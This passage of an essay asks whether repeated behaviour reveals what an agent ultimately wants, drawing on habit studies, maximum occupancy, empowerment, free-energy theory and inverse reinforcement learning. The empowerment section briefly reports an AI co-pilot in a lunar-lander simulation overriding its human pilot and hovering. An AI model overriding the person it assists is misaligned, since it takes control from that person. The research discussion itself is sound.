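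Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic demonstration in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The experimenters then used illness to put some rats off the earned kind and others off the free kind. Rats put off the earned kind pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so general sickness can't explain the difference. The pressing evidently depended on how much the rats wanted the pellets it produced.

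In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after he devalued the food, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. In the test, the 500-press rats were pressing for food they had learned to dislike, but an observer who knew only how often each rat had pressed would probably think they wanted it most.

*The Pull of the Past* (2011) describes an experiment in which David Neal and colleagues gave cinema-goers free popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who didn't usually eat popcorn at the cinema ate less of it when it was stale. Those with a strong popcorn habit ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they didn't like the stale popcorn.

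The researchers measured existing habits rather than creating them, so the habitual eaters might simply have been less fussy. Two further results count against that explanation. When people watched music videos in a meeting room, even those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate less stale popcorn than fresh. Habitual eaters in the cinema also ate less stale popcorn than fresh when the researchers asked them to use their non-dominant hand, which made eating less automatic.

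It has been much harder to produce such habits in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried to do so with extra training in five experiments, reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). One of their tasks came from an earlier study in which three days of practice had apparently made people keep responding for a snack they no longer wanted. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to the loss of an outcome's value in any of the five experiments.

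These failures don't show that people have no such habits. Laboratory training lasts hours or days, whereas someone may have eaten popcorn at the cinema for twenty years. People in an experiment also probably pay more attention than people watching a film. But the failures do mean that Ana's friend can't assume that a certain number of repetitions turned her commute into a habit.

He could try his own devaluation test. Suppose Ana first took her street because she liked to buy a pastry at the bakery there, but she no longer likes pastries. If she still walks that way, her route no longer depends on the pastries. It might be a habit in the strict sense, or it might now serve some other aim, such as a quiet walk. To use the test, he has to guess correctly which outcome Ana cares about, which is easier for an experimenter who has supplied the only outcome in the cage.

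### Choosing with and without a model

Computer scientists distinguish between model-free and model-based choice, which correspond roughly to habit and goal-directed action. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes habitual behaviour as typically model-free, meaning that the agent doesn't work out the detailed consequences of an action. In goal-directed behaviour, which is model-based, the agent uses a model of its environment to predict each action's results. Predicting takes more time but helps the agent adapt when circumstances change.

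A simple model-free learner stores one number for each action, its estimated value, and corrects it after every outcome:

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value).

The learning rate α determines how far a single outcome moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1, the stored value of Ana's street starts at 0, and every walk along it gives her a reward of 1. After 30 mornings the stored value is 0.96. Then the bakery closes, and the walk is worth 0 to her. If another street has a stored value of 0.5, she will take her old street seven more times before its value drops below 0.5 and she switches. A model-based Ana who has heard about the closure would switch on the first morning.

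The calculation also shows that a model-free choice is evidence of past rewards. Ana's left turn on the third morning after the closure reflects rewards from weeks ago. Her friend could learn from it that she once got something she liked by taking that street, but he'd be wrong to infer that she still does. Similarly, Adams's heavily trained rats had no chance to experience the lever bringing a pellet they disliked, so the lever's stored value stayed high.

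People's habitual and goal-directed behaviour may come from one system rather than two. Han and colleagues propose that both come from a single variable, which they call intention and which feeds the same machinery for producing actions. In habitual behaviour, the agent draws its intention from a distribution that does not depend on the goal. In goal-directed behaviour, it adjusts the distribution to fit the state it wants to reach. The researchers tested the idea on a simulated robot, which learned habitual behaviour first and then used the same skills to reach goals without further training.

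In this framework, a habitual action is equally probable whatever the agent's present goal, so the friend's likelihood ratio is 1 and the action is not evidence about that goal. It is still evidence about what Ana was rewarded for in the past, because those rewards shaped the habit.

### Whether habits serve goals

In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argue that habits do have goals, and that even highly practised actions remain sensitive to rewards in both animals and people. The science blogger Neuroskeptic (2020), commenting on the paper in *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, finds the argument about rewards convincing but has doubts about how the paper handles mistakes.

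Someone who sets out for the shops and absent-mindedly drives to work is the hard case for Kruglanski and Szumowska. The usual explanation is that getting into the car in the morning triggered the route to work, although it served no goal she had that day. Kruglanski and Szumowska argue instead that the situation triggered the goal of getting to work, which overrode her plan to go shopping because she wasn't paying enough attention to stop it.

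In the Stroop effect, people find it hard to name the colour of a word's ink when the word is the name of another colour. Most psychologists take this as evidence that reading is automatic. Kruglanski and Szumowska suggest that here too people have a well-established goal, reading the word, which conflicts with the goal of naming the ink colour. Neuroskeptic asks whether this makes any prediction that the usual explanation doesn't, and it's hard to see one. If any habitual action can have its own hidden goal, the claim that every habit has a goal is difficult to refute.

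By contrast, Wendy Wood, Asaf Mazar and David Neal argue in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (2022) that habits and goals are separate systems that interact. In their view, a familiar setting brings the habitual response to mind directly. They say that direct tests have failed to find hidden goals behind such responses, and that people's slips show habitual responses becoming active whatever the person is trying to do. A habit can still work alongside a goal, as when someone who wants to get to work drives there by habit.

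The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The stale popcorn study supports Wood and her colleagues, because people ate popcorn they disliked, but only in a cinema, and it is hard to name a goal that this achieves. De Wit's five failed attempts to induce habits fit Kruglanski and Szumowska's view better, because people kept responding to changes in the value of the outcome however much they had practised.

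If Kruglanski and Szumowska are right, Ana's left turn serves a goal, so her friend can learn something from it. But that goal is probably to get to work, which is instrumental, and it may be active only because she has just stepped out of her front door. He can infer that she wasn't acting on a desire for novelty at that moment, but not that she doesn't want novelty for its own sake. If Wood, Mazar and Neal are right, the turn may not need a present goal, and he has to look at how the habit began or at what Ana does when something interrupts it.

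On both views, a repeated action can fail to serve a person's main aim, which is the point that matters most to the argument from habit. They differ on whether such an action always has some lesser goal.

How often this matters depends on how much of life is habitual. For *How Habitual Is Everyday Life?* (2025), Amanda Rebar and colleagues prompted 105 people on their phones at random moments, six times a day for a week, to report what they were doing. About 65% of the reported behaviours were triggered by habit, and 46% were both triggered by habit and matched the person's intentions.

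By those figures, people also intended around 70% of the behaviour they started habitually. A habit is therefore decent evidence of what somebody intends in an ordinary sense, such as brushing her teeth or getting to the office. But the measure relies on people judging how automatic their own behaviour was, which may be difficult, and we can't tell what somebody ultimately wants from her intention to get to the office.

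### A guest who can't stop eating chips

People can also choose repeatedly, with their full attention, and still wish they hadn't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a guest at a party who finishes a bowl of chips. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that too, then goes home feeling that he ate too many. The host inferred the guest's preferences from his behaviour, and made things worse by refilling the bowl.

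Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as having two selves. System 1 makes quick, impulsive decisions, and System 2 makes reflective, long-term ones. Their main application is an online platform that shows a user one item after another. Whenever System 1 finds an item entertaining enough, she automatically moves on to the next. If System 2 were deciding, she would stay only as long as her time there was worth more than whatever else she could be doing.

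In the model, each kind of content has three features. The probability that an item entertains System 1 is *p*, and the probability that System 2 keeps benefiting from the session after each item is *q*. The average value of an item to System 2, while it is still benefiting, is *v*. Under a simple version of these assumptions, the user sees an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) items that System 2 values, followed by an average of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) more that only System 1 wants.

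Suppose that *v* is 3 and that the time each item takes is worth 1 to her elsewhere. Two kinds of content then compare as follows:

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items of value to System 2 | Further items | Total items seen | Net value to System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like salad | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| Like chips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

She sees more items of the second kind, but that content is worth much less to her. A well-meaning platform that measured only how long she stayed would offer her more of it. This doesn't happen with all content. Kleinberg and colleagues also work out conditions under which maximising the time people spend nearly maximises what they value, and suggest that the most-watched calculus tutorial may well be the best one.

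The model applies better to Ana's dinners than to her street. A familiar meal might tempt her when she is hungry and tired, even if she looks back on the week and wishes she had tried something new. If temptation explains her dinners, her friend could count 300 identical meals and learn mostly about her impulsive side.

An observer would learn more about what Ana wants by comparing what she chooses on the spot with what she chooses in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues point to research on shopping for groceries online and in person, and on ordering DVDs by post and streaming films immediately, where what people want in the moment can differ from what they think they should have. If Ana eats the same dinner at home every night but books unfamiliar restaurants a week ahead, the bookings are evidence that, on reflection, she does value novelty.

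But Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the preferences of System 2, the reflective self, are the person's true preferences. Booking an adventurous meal for next Thursday takes no courage tonight, so the booking may partly reflect the person Ana would like to be. Whether she turns up and orders something she has never eaten is better evidence of what she wants.

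## How has the argument fared against theories of a single ultimate aim?

The argument from habit has led defenders of single-aim theories to say more about what their theories imply, but it has rarely persuaded them to give one up. When a critic points to behaviour that seems to ignore the supposed aim, defenders usually answer that the behaviour serves the aim indirectly, or that the critic has misunderstood the aim. These answers may be right, but each adds an assumption to rescue the theory, which makes the theory less probable. If defenders could find such an assumption for every possible behaviour, the theory would no longer imply anything about what people do.

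Such theories claim that an agent has only one ultimate aim, so a single clear refusal to pursue that aim should refute them. Ana's friend can therefore ask which of her choices each theory rules out, and whether it still rules them out after its defenders have replied.

### The maximum occupancy principle

According to the maximum occupancy principle, people and animals ultimately aim for the widest possible variety of future actions and states. On this view, they eat and avoid danger only because a starved or injured agent can't do much afterwards. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) sets out the principle in detail. The principle comes closer than any other theory discussed here to what Ana says about herself.

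The principle measures variety by entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that researchers have applied to people's movements. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, give a formula for the value of being in a state *s*, which in slightly different notation is

*V*(*s*) = the expected sum, over all future steps *t*, of δᵗ × (*A*ₜ + *w* × *S*ₜ).

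*A*ₜ is the entropy of the agent's own choice at step *t*, and *S*ₜ is the entropy of what happens after it acts. The weight *w* sets how much *S*ₜ counts, and δ discounts later steps. The agent seeks the policy that maximizes *V*. *A*ₜ is 2 bits if Ana is equally likely to take any of her four streets, and zero if she always takes the same one. A dead agent has only one "action" left, so all its later terms are zero. The principle therefore implies that agents try to survive.

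Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the formula in simulations by comparing agents that followed it with agents that sought an ordinary reward. The reward was food in the first simulation below and staying alive in the others. They also added random moves to the reward-seekers so that both kinds of agent survived about equally long.

| Simulation | Agent seeking maximum occupancy | Agent seeking reward |
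|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, each with food in a corner | Visits all four rooms | Spends most of its time near one food source |
| A mouse that must lure a cat away from food | Circles an obstacle about equally often in each direction | Circles clockwise up to 90% of the time |
| A cart balancing a pole | Swings the pole from side to side | Keeps the pole nearly upright |
| A four-legged robot | Walks, jumps and spins | Often stays in one place |

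In the four rooms, the occupancy-seeking agent went straight to food when its energy was low, with almost no variation, and wandered again afterwards. An agent that moved purely at random starved before it had explored much.

In these simulations, repetition is good evidence about the aim. Suppose an observer sees the mouse circle clockwise ten times in a row, and each circuit is independent of the last. The probability of this is about 0.35 for a reward-seeker that goes clockwise 90% of the time, and about 0.001 for a mouse that goes either way equally often. The likelihood ratio is roughly 360 in favour of the reward-seeker.

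Moreno-Bote and colleagues claim that real animals rarely collapse into repetitive behaviour, and that people usually regard this as a sign of a disorder when it happens. They cite rats that prefer exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food, and zebrafish that keep swimming although every place is equally rewarding. The claim is hard to accept as a description of everyday human life. About a third of the drivers tracked by GPS used a single route for a routine trip, and people wouldn't regard that as a sign of a disorder.

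"Collapse" could mean something more extreme, as when a simulated robot rewarded for moving right ends up doing nothing but running that way. Hardly anyone lives like that, so the claim is true in this sense. But people with several ordinary aims, such as food, company and rest, would also do many different things, so a varied life is not much evidence for a single aim of variety.

According to the review, an agent may also behave habitually or predictably now if this gives it more options later. The theory implies how large that later gain must be. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the best policy has the same form as the softmax rule. When *w* is zero, δ times the value of the state an action leads to replaces β times the action's utility. For Ana to have an even chance of taking the same street on all 240 working days of a year, that street must bring her extra variety later that is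 worth, after discounting, about five free choices among four equal options.

Five extra choices is a small gain, and she might make it in a morning if the familiar street leaves her mind free. But she would have to make it every day, and from that street in particular. Her job may well pay for her travels, but she can get to work by any of the four streets. The London commuters who kept to slower journeys until a strike disrupted them are a harder case, because a slower journey leaves less time for everything else.

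Defenders of the principle can reply in two ways. Moreno-Bote and colleagues say that limits on memory and planning constrain what agents can do, so a commuter may not have worked out the better route. They count paths of thought as well as movement, so Ana could be exploring new ideas while she walks the same street.

With these additions, the principle rules out very little that Ana's friend could observe. In a simulation, the programmer has listed every state and action, so an agent that always circled clockwise would contradict it. Nobody has made such a list for Ana, and her friend can't see her thoughts. The weight *w* gives defenders even more freedom. In one simulation, an agent could open or shut a fence around a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time with *w* at 0 and almost always with *w* at 1, because the pet's movements then counted as variety. Both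 patterns fit the principle unless someone fixes *w* in advance.

The principle is less convincing in an example that Moreno-Bote and colleagues themselves offer as a caricature, to show what the theory implies at its limit. By this principle, a gambler who found a roulette wheel with a vast number of possible bets should keep playing for ever, since each bet leads to new sequences of actions and states. Most people would presumably get bored and leave, even if they could afford to stay.

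### Empowerment

If *w* is negative, the same formula approximates another theory, on which agents prefer actions with predictable results. Empowerment measures how many different futures an agent can reliably bring about. More exactly, it is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about those states. Suppose Ana can reach any of 16 places in five steps, and each step takes her exactly where she intends. Her empowerment over five steps is then log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If her steps took her to random places whatever she did, her empowerment would be zero, even though she would still end up in many different places.

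Routine is poor evidence against the aim of keeping one's options open. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated empowerment-seekers in the four rooms, the agents mostly went back and forth between the food and the middle of a room, from which they could reach the most places.

A more serious objection is that people use up their options as well as accumulate them. They pay $100 for a good meal, board a tourist submarine where they can do almost nothing for an hour, or tie themselves to trees in protest. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell faced this objection in an online discussion, after arguing that bacteria, chimpanzees and people all act as if they were maximising empowerment. He had also proposed that a powerful AI system could serve people well by maximising their empowerment. Critics worried that such a system would push people to save resources and never use them.

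They pointed to an experiment in which an AI co-pilot helped a human fly a simulated lunar lander. When the co-pilot put too much weight on the pilot's empowerment, it tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go.

Cannell agreed that maximising long-term empowerment favours saving over spending. He suggested setting the discount rate to match people's own, so that the system would give up some options in the distant future to have more soon. He thought the lander hovered only because the game was so short. If fuel were limited, a crash were fatal and the pilot had years of work to do after landing, landing safely would be the empowering choice.

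This is a good answer about the lander, but it doesn't work for the meal. If Ana spends $100 on dinner, she has fewer options tomorrow and fewer in ten years, so no discount rate makes the dinner more empowering than keeping the money, unless she meets someone there who can help her later. In his fuller position, Cannell claims only that empowerment approximates the long-term part of what people value, and he would have the system learn their short-term values directly. That is much more plausible, but it gives Ana at least two aims, options later and enjoyment now.

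It also makes the theory harder to test. One critic pointed out that it is hard to choose a cut-off for how far ahead the system should look. If the cut-off is too short, the system hardly considers the future, and if it is too long, the system never lets anyone spend money. A defender who is free to choose the cut-off could count any purchase as short-term enjoyment and any saving as empowerment. Another critic objected that people and animals play long before they could know that playing will bring them power, so they seem to want fun for its own sake.

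### The free-energy principle and the dark room

Against theories of novelty or variety, critics point to routine. Against the free-energy principle, they point to people's refusal to settle for the most predictable life available. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the principle, on which living things act so as to minimise surprise. "Surprise" here is a technical term for how improbable a sensation is under the agent's model of the world:

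surprise = −log₂ P(sensation, given the model).

A sensation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and rarer ones have more. Agents can't usually calculate surprise directly, so they minimise free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise.

An agent that aims only to minimise surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since such a room seems to offer the least surprise, but people don't do this. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* reports that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has repeated this objection more recently and added that there is more to life than reducing surprise. Pointing out that people get hungry doesn't help the theory much, because someone lying in the dark can predict her growing hunger very well.

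Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed the problem in 2012 in the form of a conversation. Friston answered that surprise depends on the model as well as on the sensations. Suppose Ana's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among 16 everyday scenes. Each glance at an everyday scene has a surprise of about 4 bits, while each glance at the darkness has 6.6 bits. The dark room never changes, but it surprises her more than everyday scenes do, so she leaves. Cave animals have different models, so they stay. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, a bat might expect long periods in the dark, but a human doesn't. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* goes further and treats the problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

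The answer works only if Ana's expectations don't change. If she stayed for a day and came to expect darkness with 99% probability, each glance would carry about 0.01 bits of surprise, and she would have no reason to leave. Similarly, Thornton, an expert on information theory, argued that the principle is true by definition if theorists can give agents any model they like, and that if they can't, it implies that agents behave stupidly. Friston accepted that his account contains a tautology and compared it to natural selection, in which organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to the principle, still worried that it was too accommodating.

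Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) turned this worry into a dilemma. Either people really predict that they won't linger in dark rooms, which seems false, or a theorist can attribute a suitable prediction to them whatever they do, which makes the theory trivial. A theorist could say, for example, that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compared this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Skinner said that people who talk to themselves when nobody rewards them for it are reinforcing themselves, and the linguist Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" used in this way explained nothing.

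They also discussed whether some predictions might be immune to evidence. Perhaps Ana can't stop predicting that she drinks when she is thirsty, so she has to find water to make the prediction true. But people revise such predictions when the water is unsafe, or they are fasting or on hunger strike.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that agents have an optimistic bias, expecting to be fed and healthy and acting to make this true. How strongly an expectation drives action depends on its precision, roughly the confidence behind it. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than bodily ones. Precision can also come from repeating an action, which is how Van de Cruys and colleagues explain habits.

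This would explain Ana's commute well, since a year of left turns would have given her a very precise expectation of turning left. But if she suddenly went right, a defender could say that her expectation of being an adventurous person had become more precise. To rule out either explanation, he would have to measure the precisions before she reached the corner.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, imagined a better room, with a drip and a thermostat to keep the body in perfect condition, and doubted that anyone would stay there either. Defenders could add that people also optimistically expect to see friends and go hiking. But an optimistic prediction is roughly a prediction that one will get what one wants, and the theory was supposed to replace wants with predictions. An optimistic ascetic, for example, expects a day of solitary meditation because she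 wants one.

Pessimistic predictions are a better test, because the theory appears to rule out something that people do. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may take less cash and ask her friends to watch her. If people act to make their predictions come true, she should drink more, and her friends, who now expect it too, should encourage her. Sun and Firestone consider the reply that she secretly predicts she will stay sober. That would make the theory fit her behaviour, but only by assuming that people are badly mistaken about their own predictions.

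Seth, Millidge and colleagues defended the theory differently in *Curious Inferences*. They argued that an agent that minimises surprise over a long period should explore now, because what it learns will help it avoid surprises later. In their formal version, an agent minimises *expected* free energy, which includes one term that rewards gaining information and another that rewards fulfilling existing expectations. Sun and Firestone objected that Seth and colleagues never say how long the period is. They added that people replay songs they know by heart, which teaches them almost nothing, and that terminally ill patients take exciting trips although they have little time left to use what they learn.

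The replayed song is another argument from habit, against the idea that people explore in order to predict better. It isn't decisive, because hearing the expected song fulfils an expectation. The patient's trip is harder to explain, unless she had long expected to take it. Because the theory has two terms, a defender can usually find one that fits the behaviour, so the balance between them has to be fixed in advance.

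Defenders disagree somewhat about how testable the theory is. Van de Cruys and colleagues call its claims highly testable, because once someone has specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else must follow. Seth and colleagues describe the principle as a framework, not a testable hypothesis, though they say it helps researchers build models that make testable predictions about things like eye movements.

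Some precise versions do rule out a great deal. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, who favour a rival theory, proved that the best policy in one version is deterministic, so the agent varies its actions only when several are equally good. In a predictable world with an endless future, it behaves like an agent rewarded only for being alive. Few people would accept that as a complete explanation of why people dance or write poetry. The broad principle can accommodate both activities, but only because it doesn't specify in advance what people expect.

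Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, argues that capturing a phenomenon, however precisely, doesn't show that a theorist has found the mechanism behind it. Correcting predictions step by step, for example, may take too long for someone facing a lion. A theory could describe everything Ana does as minimising surprise even if her brain uses a quite different mechanism.

### What shaped an agent and what it wants

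The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky speculated that a system trained hard to predict humans might come to like small human-like things that are much easier to predict than real people. Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, replied that human brains are trained to predict what they will see, yet people hardly ever want to sit in a dark room to improve their accuracy. He took this as evidence that training a system to predict well doesn't make it value correct predictions for their own sake.

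One reader answered that he had sometimes wanted more predictability, for instance in a history class where too many people were talking at once. Pope then admitted he had overclaimed a little. He said the brain might reward something like predictable surroundings, or people might learn to dislike unpredictable ones if bad things tend to follow. He still thought people rarely give visual predictability much weight.

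Another reader objected that Pope had answered the wrong claim. Yudkowsky had speculated about liking things that are easy to predict, which isn't the same as valuing correct predictions. It would be more relevant to ask whether people like looking at easily predicted things, and even that would be weak evidence, because prediction is only one of many influences on what people come to like. The objection seems right. Someone may love regular patterns on her wallpaper and still go out every day. This shows that predictability isn't all she wants, but it doesn't show whether learning to predict gave her the taste for patterns.

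The same question arises for inclusive fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives reproduce. If this were everyone's ultimate aim, celibate monks and happily childless couples would be hard to explain. The usual reply is that evolution favoured desires, such as those for sex, food and status, that tended to spread genes in the past, and that people now pursue these things for their own sake. This is a good reply, but it gives up the claim that people ultimately want fitness. A couple's decision not to have children then no longer counts against the theory, though biologists can still use fitness to explain why people have certain desires, and can test those explanations.

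### The noisy television

A better way to test theories of ultimate aims is to find a situation where they predict different behaviour. Machine learning researchers found one in the "noisy TV" problem. An agent that seeks surprise can get stuck in front of a screen of random images, because it never learns to predict the next one. An agent that seeks information should eventually leave, since there is nothing to learn. Moreno-Bote and colleagues note that the information-seeking agent could still be trapped if it never realised that the images were random.

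Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a version for people. Modirshanechi's comparison of 21 people with simulated agents seems to be an earlier report on part of the same experiment. Participants saw an image on a screen and clicked one of three disks to move to another image. Six images formed a path to a prize, and two were traps that sent people back towards the start. At the fourth image on the path, one disk led to one of 50 further images, chosen at random. From there, two disks led to another random image and the third led back to the path.

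The researchers analysed data from 57 people, who each had to find a prize five times. They told everyone there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but arranged the task so that each person would almost certainly keep finding the same one. Someone who had found the 4-franc prize had no financial reason to look further, while someone who had found the 2-franc prize had a good one.

People who had found 2 francs spent the most time among the random images, and they searched for about as long in the last round as in the second. An ideal information-seeker would have lost interest as it learned how the images worked. Some people who had already found 4 francs also kept exploring. Not knowing the way to the prize doesn't seem to explain this, because 30 of the 57 could afterwards draw the whole path from the traps to the last image before the prize.

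Continued exploration is evidence against information as the aim, but people seeking either novelty or surprise would keep exploring. To tell these two aims apart, Modirshanechi and colleagues had to look at individual choices. Their simulated novelty-seekers preferred the images they had seen least often, while surprise-seekers preferred the actions with the least predictable results. The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty-seeking model best explained most people's behaviour, with the information-seeking model second. The novelty-seeking model predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

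Modirshanechi and colleagues treat their models, which have about 30 adjustable parameters, as summaries of behaviour that may not match what goes on in people's minds. The people studied could also click from one image to the next, so the result may not apply to someone who can only watch. Even so, each candidate aim could have failed the test, and seeking information did worse than seeking novelty for a reason that anyone can check.

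The experiment doesn't make novelty anyone's only ultimate aim, since the best model combined it with a separate desire for money.

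## Can behaviour alone settle what an agent ultimately wants?

Behaviour alone can't settle what an agent ultimately wants. Even if an observer knew what the agent would do in every situation, he could explain it by many different aims, depending on how he assumed the agent turns aims into actions. Ana's friend, for example, has been assuming that the more she values a street, the more likely she is to take it. Without some such assumption, he couldn't infer anything about her interest in novelty from any number of left turns.

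### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning computes a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They identified a key difficulty, which is that many different functions do so. One of them is zero everywhere. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal when nothing earns any reward, so this function fits any behaviour. A function that gives the agent one point for doing exactly what it does in each situation, and nothing for anything else, also fits.

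Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That excludes the zero function, but it doesn't show that the chosen function is the agent's real aim. Ana's real aim may make her usual street only slightly better than the others.

If the friend only wants to imitate Ana in her present surroundings, he can use any reward function that fits her behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that he needs the right reward function to predict what she will do when her surroundings change. For example, he can't use the zero function to predict which streets she will take in a new city.

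### Moving the reward without changing the behaviour

Reward shaping changes a reward function in a way that leaves the best policy the same. It gives every place a number called a potential, written Φ, and adjusts the reward for each step:

new reward = old reward + δ × Φ(next place) − Φ(present place).

Suppose δ, the discount on each later step, is 0.9, and Ana chooses between her usual street, which has a bakery at the far end, and the canal path. She gets 3 points for a pastry at the bakery and 1 point for the view when she steps onto the canal path. We then assign the usual street a potential of 3 and every other place a potential of 0.

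| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to the usual street | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 |
| Usual street to the office, past the bakery | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = 0 |
| Home to the canal path | 1 | 1 |
| Canal path to the office | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole walk by the usual street** | 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 2.7 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.7 |
| **Whole walk by the canal** | 1 | 1 |

Both functions make the usual street better by 1.7 points. With the original function, Ana walks that way for the pastry, while with the shaped one she likes stepping onto the street and gets nothing from the bakery. The totals match because the potential of a place is added to the reward when she arrives and subtracted when she leaves. Only the potential of her starting point could affect the total, and it would affect every route equally.

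Ana's mistakes and occasional detours would give the friend more information, but still not enough. Cao and colleagues consider an agent that follows the softmax rule, and an observer who knows β, δ and the exact probability of every action. In the notation used here, the reward functions that fit are

reward for an action = ln(its probability) ÷ β + *V*(present place) − δ × *V*(next place),

where *V* is the total reward the agent can expect from a place onwards, including a bonus for varying its actions. The observer doesn't know *V*, and Cao and colleagues prove that he can fill in any numbers he likes. Each choice of *V* gives exactly one reward function, and that function reproduces the behaviour perfectly.

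This is less surprising once we count the unknowns. If Ana can take four streets from a junction, the friend has four rewards to find. He can learn only three independent probabilities from her behaviour, because the probabilities for the four streets must add up to one, so he is one number short at every junction, however long he watches.

### Watching in more than one setting

The friend can recover some of the missing numbers by watching Ana in different settings. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can work out an agent's reward function, up to a constant, by watching it act under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments.

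The pastry example shows why a change of discount factor helps. If Ana became so impatient that δ fell to 0.3, a pastry at the end of the street would be worth only 0.9 to her when she set out, and she would switch to the canal path, which is still worth 1. If she instead liked stepping onto the street, that would still be worth 2.7 and she wouldn't switch. People don't change their patience to suit an observer, but *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers two agents who share a reward function and discount the future differently. The friend could use this approach only if he already knew that the two people had the same aim.

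A change in where the streets lead is easier to find. Suppose roadworks forced Ana off her street before she reached the bakery. She would switch to the canal if she had come for the pastry, but not if she just liked the street. This test can still fail to rule out the shaped function. Written out in full, that function takes away 3 points whenever she leaves the street, and only getting a pastry cancels the loss, so it also predicts that she will switch. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an action in a given place earns the same reward in both environments, wherever it leads. To use their result, the friend would have to treat the bakery as a place of its own.

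The environments also have to differ in enough ways. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the observer fails if shaping the agent's true reward function with one potential in the first environment, and with another in the second, can produce the same function both times, and that function differs from the true one by more than a constant. It would then fit the behaviour in both environments as well as the true function does. Closing a single street usually doesn't rule out all such functions, though moving to a new city would rule out many more of them.

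### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent chooses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

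Their basic theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores its input and always produces the policy will do. Ana's year of left turns fits at least these three accounts:

| Account of Ana | What earns reward | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A competent planner who likes the familiar | 1 for the usual street, 0 for any other | Takes the street with the highest reward |
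| A perfectly perverse planner who likes novelty | 0 for the usual street, 1 for any other | Takes the street with the lowest reward |
| A fixed rule | Nothing | Takes the usual street whatever the rewards are |

The perverse Ana has to be as skilled as the competent one, since finding the worst street every time is as hard as finding the best. More observation can't separate these accounts, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, including ones that never come up. Watching her in a new city doesn't help either, since each account can also explain what she does there.

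Ana's behaviour rules out no reward function, which is a problem for anyone who wants to act on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to a helper that knows nothing about her reward function. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function on which its regret, the amount by which its policy falls short of the best possible one, is at least half of the worst regret possible. The helper can't rule out that this reward function is Ana's.

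### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right account

The natural response is to choose the simplest account. Scientists do this all the time, and "Ana likes the familiar" sounds much simpler than "Ana likes novelty but always picks the street she likes least". Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Their argument has three parts:

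1. Any planner and reward function that fit Ana's behaviour can generate her policy, if one simply runs the planner. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. The fixed rule with no reward is one. Another is a planner that takes whatever earns most now, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does anyway. These are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
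3. Take the pair that sensible people would accept, reverse every reward, and make the planner aim for the opposite of what it is given. The two reversals cancel, so behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

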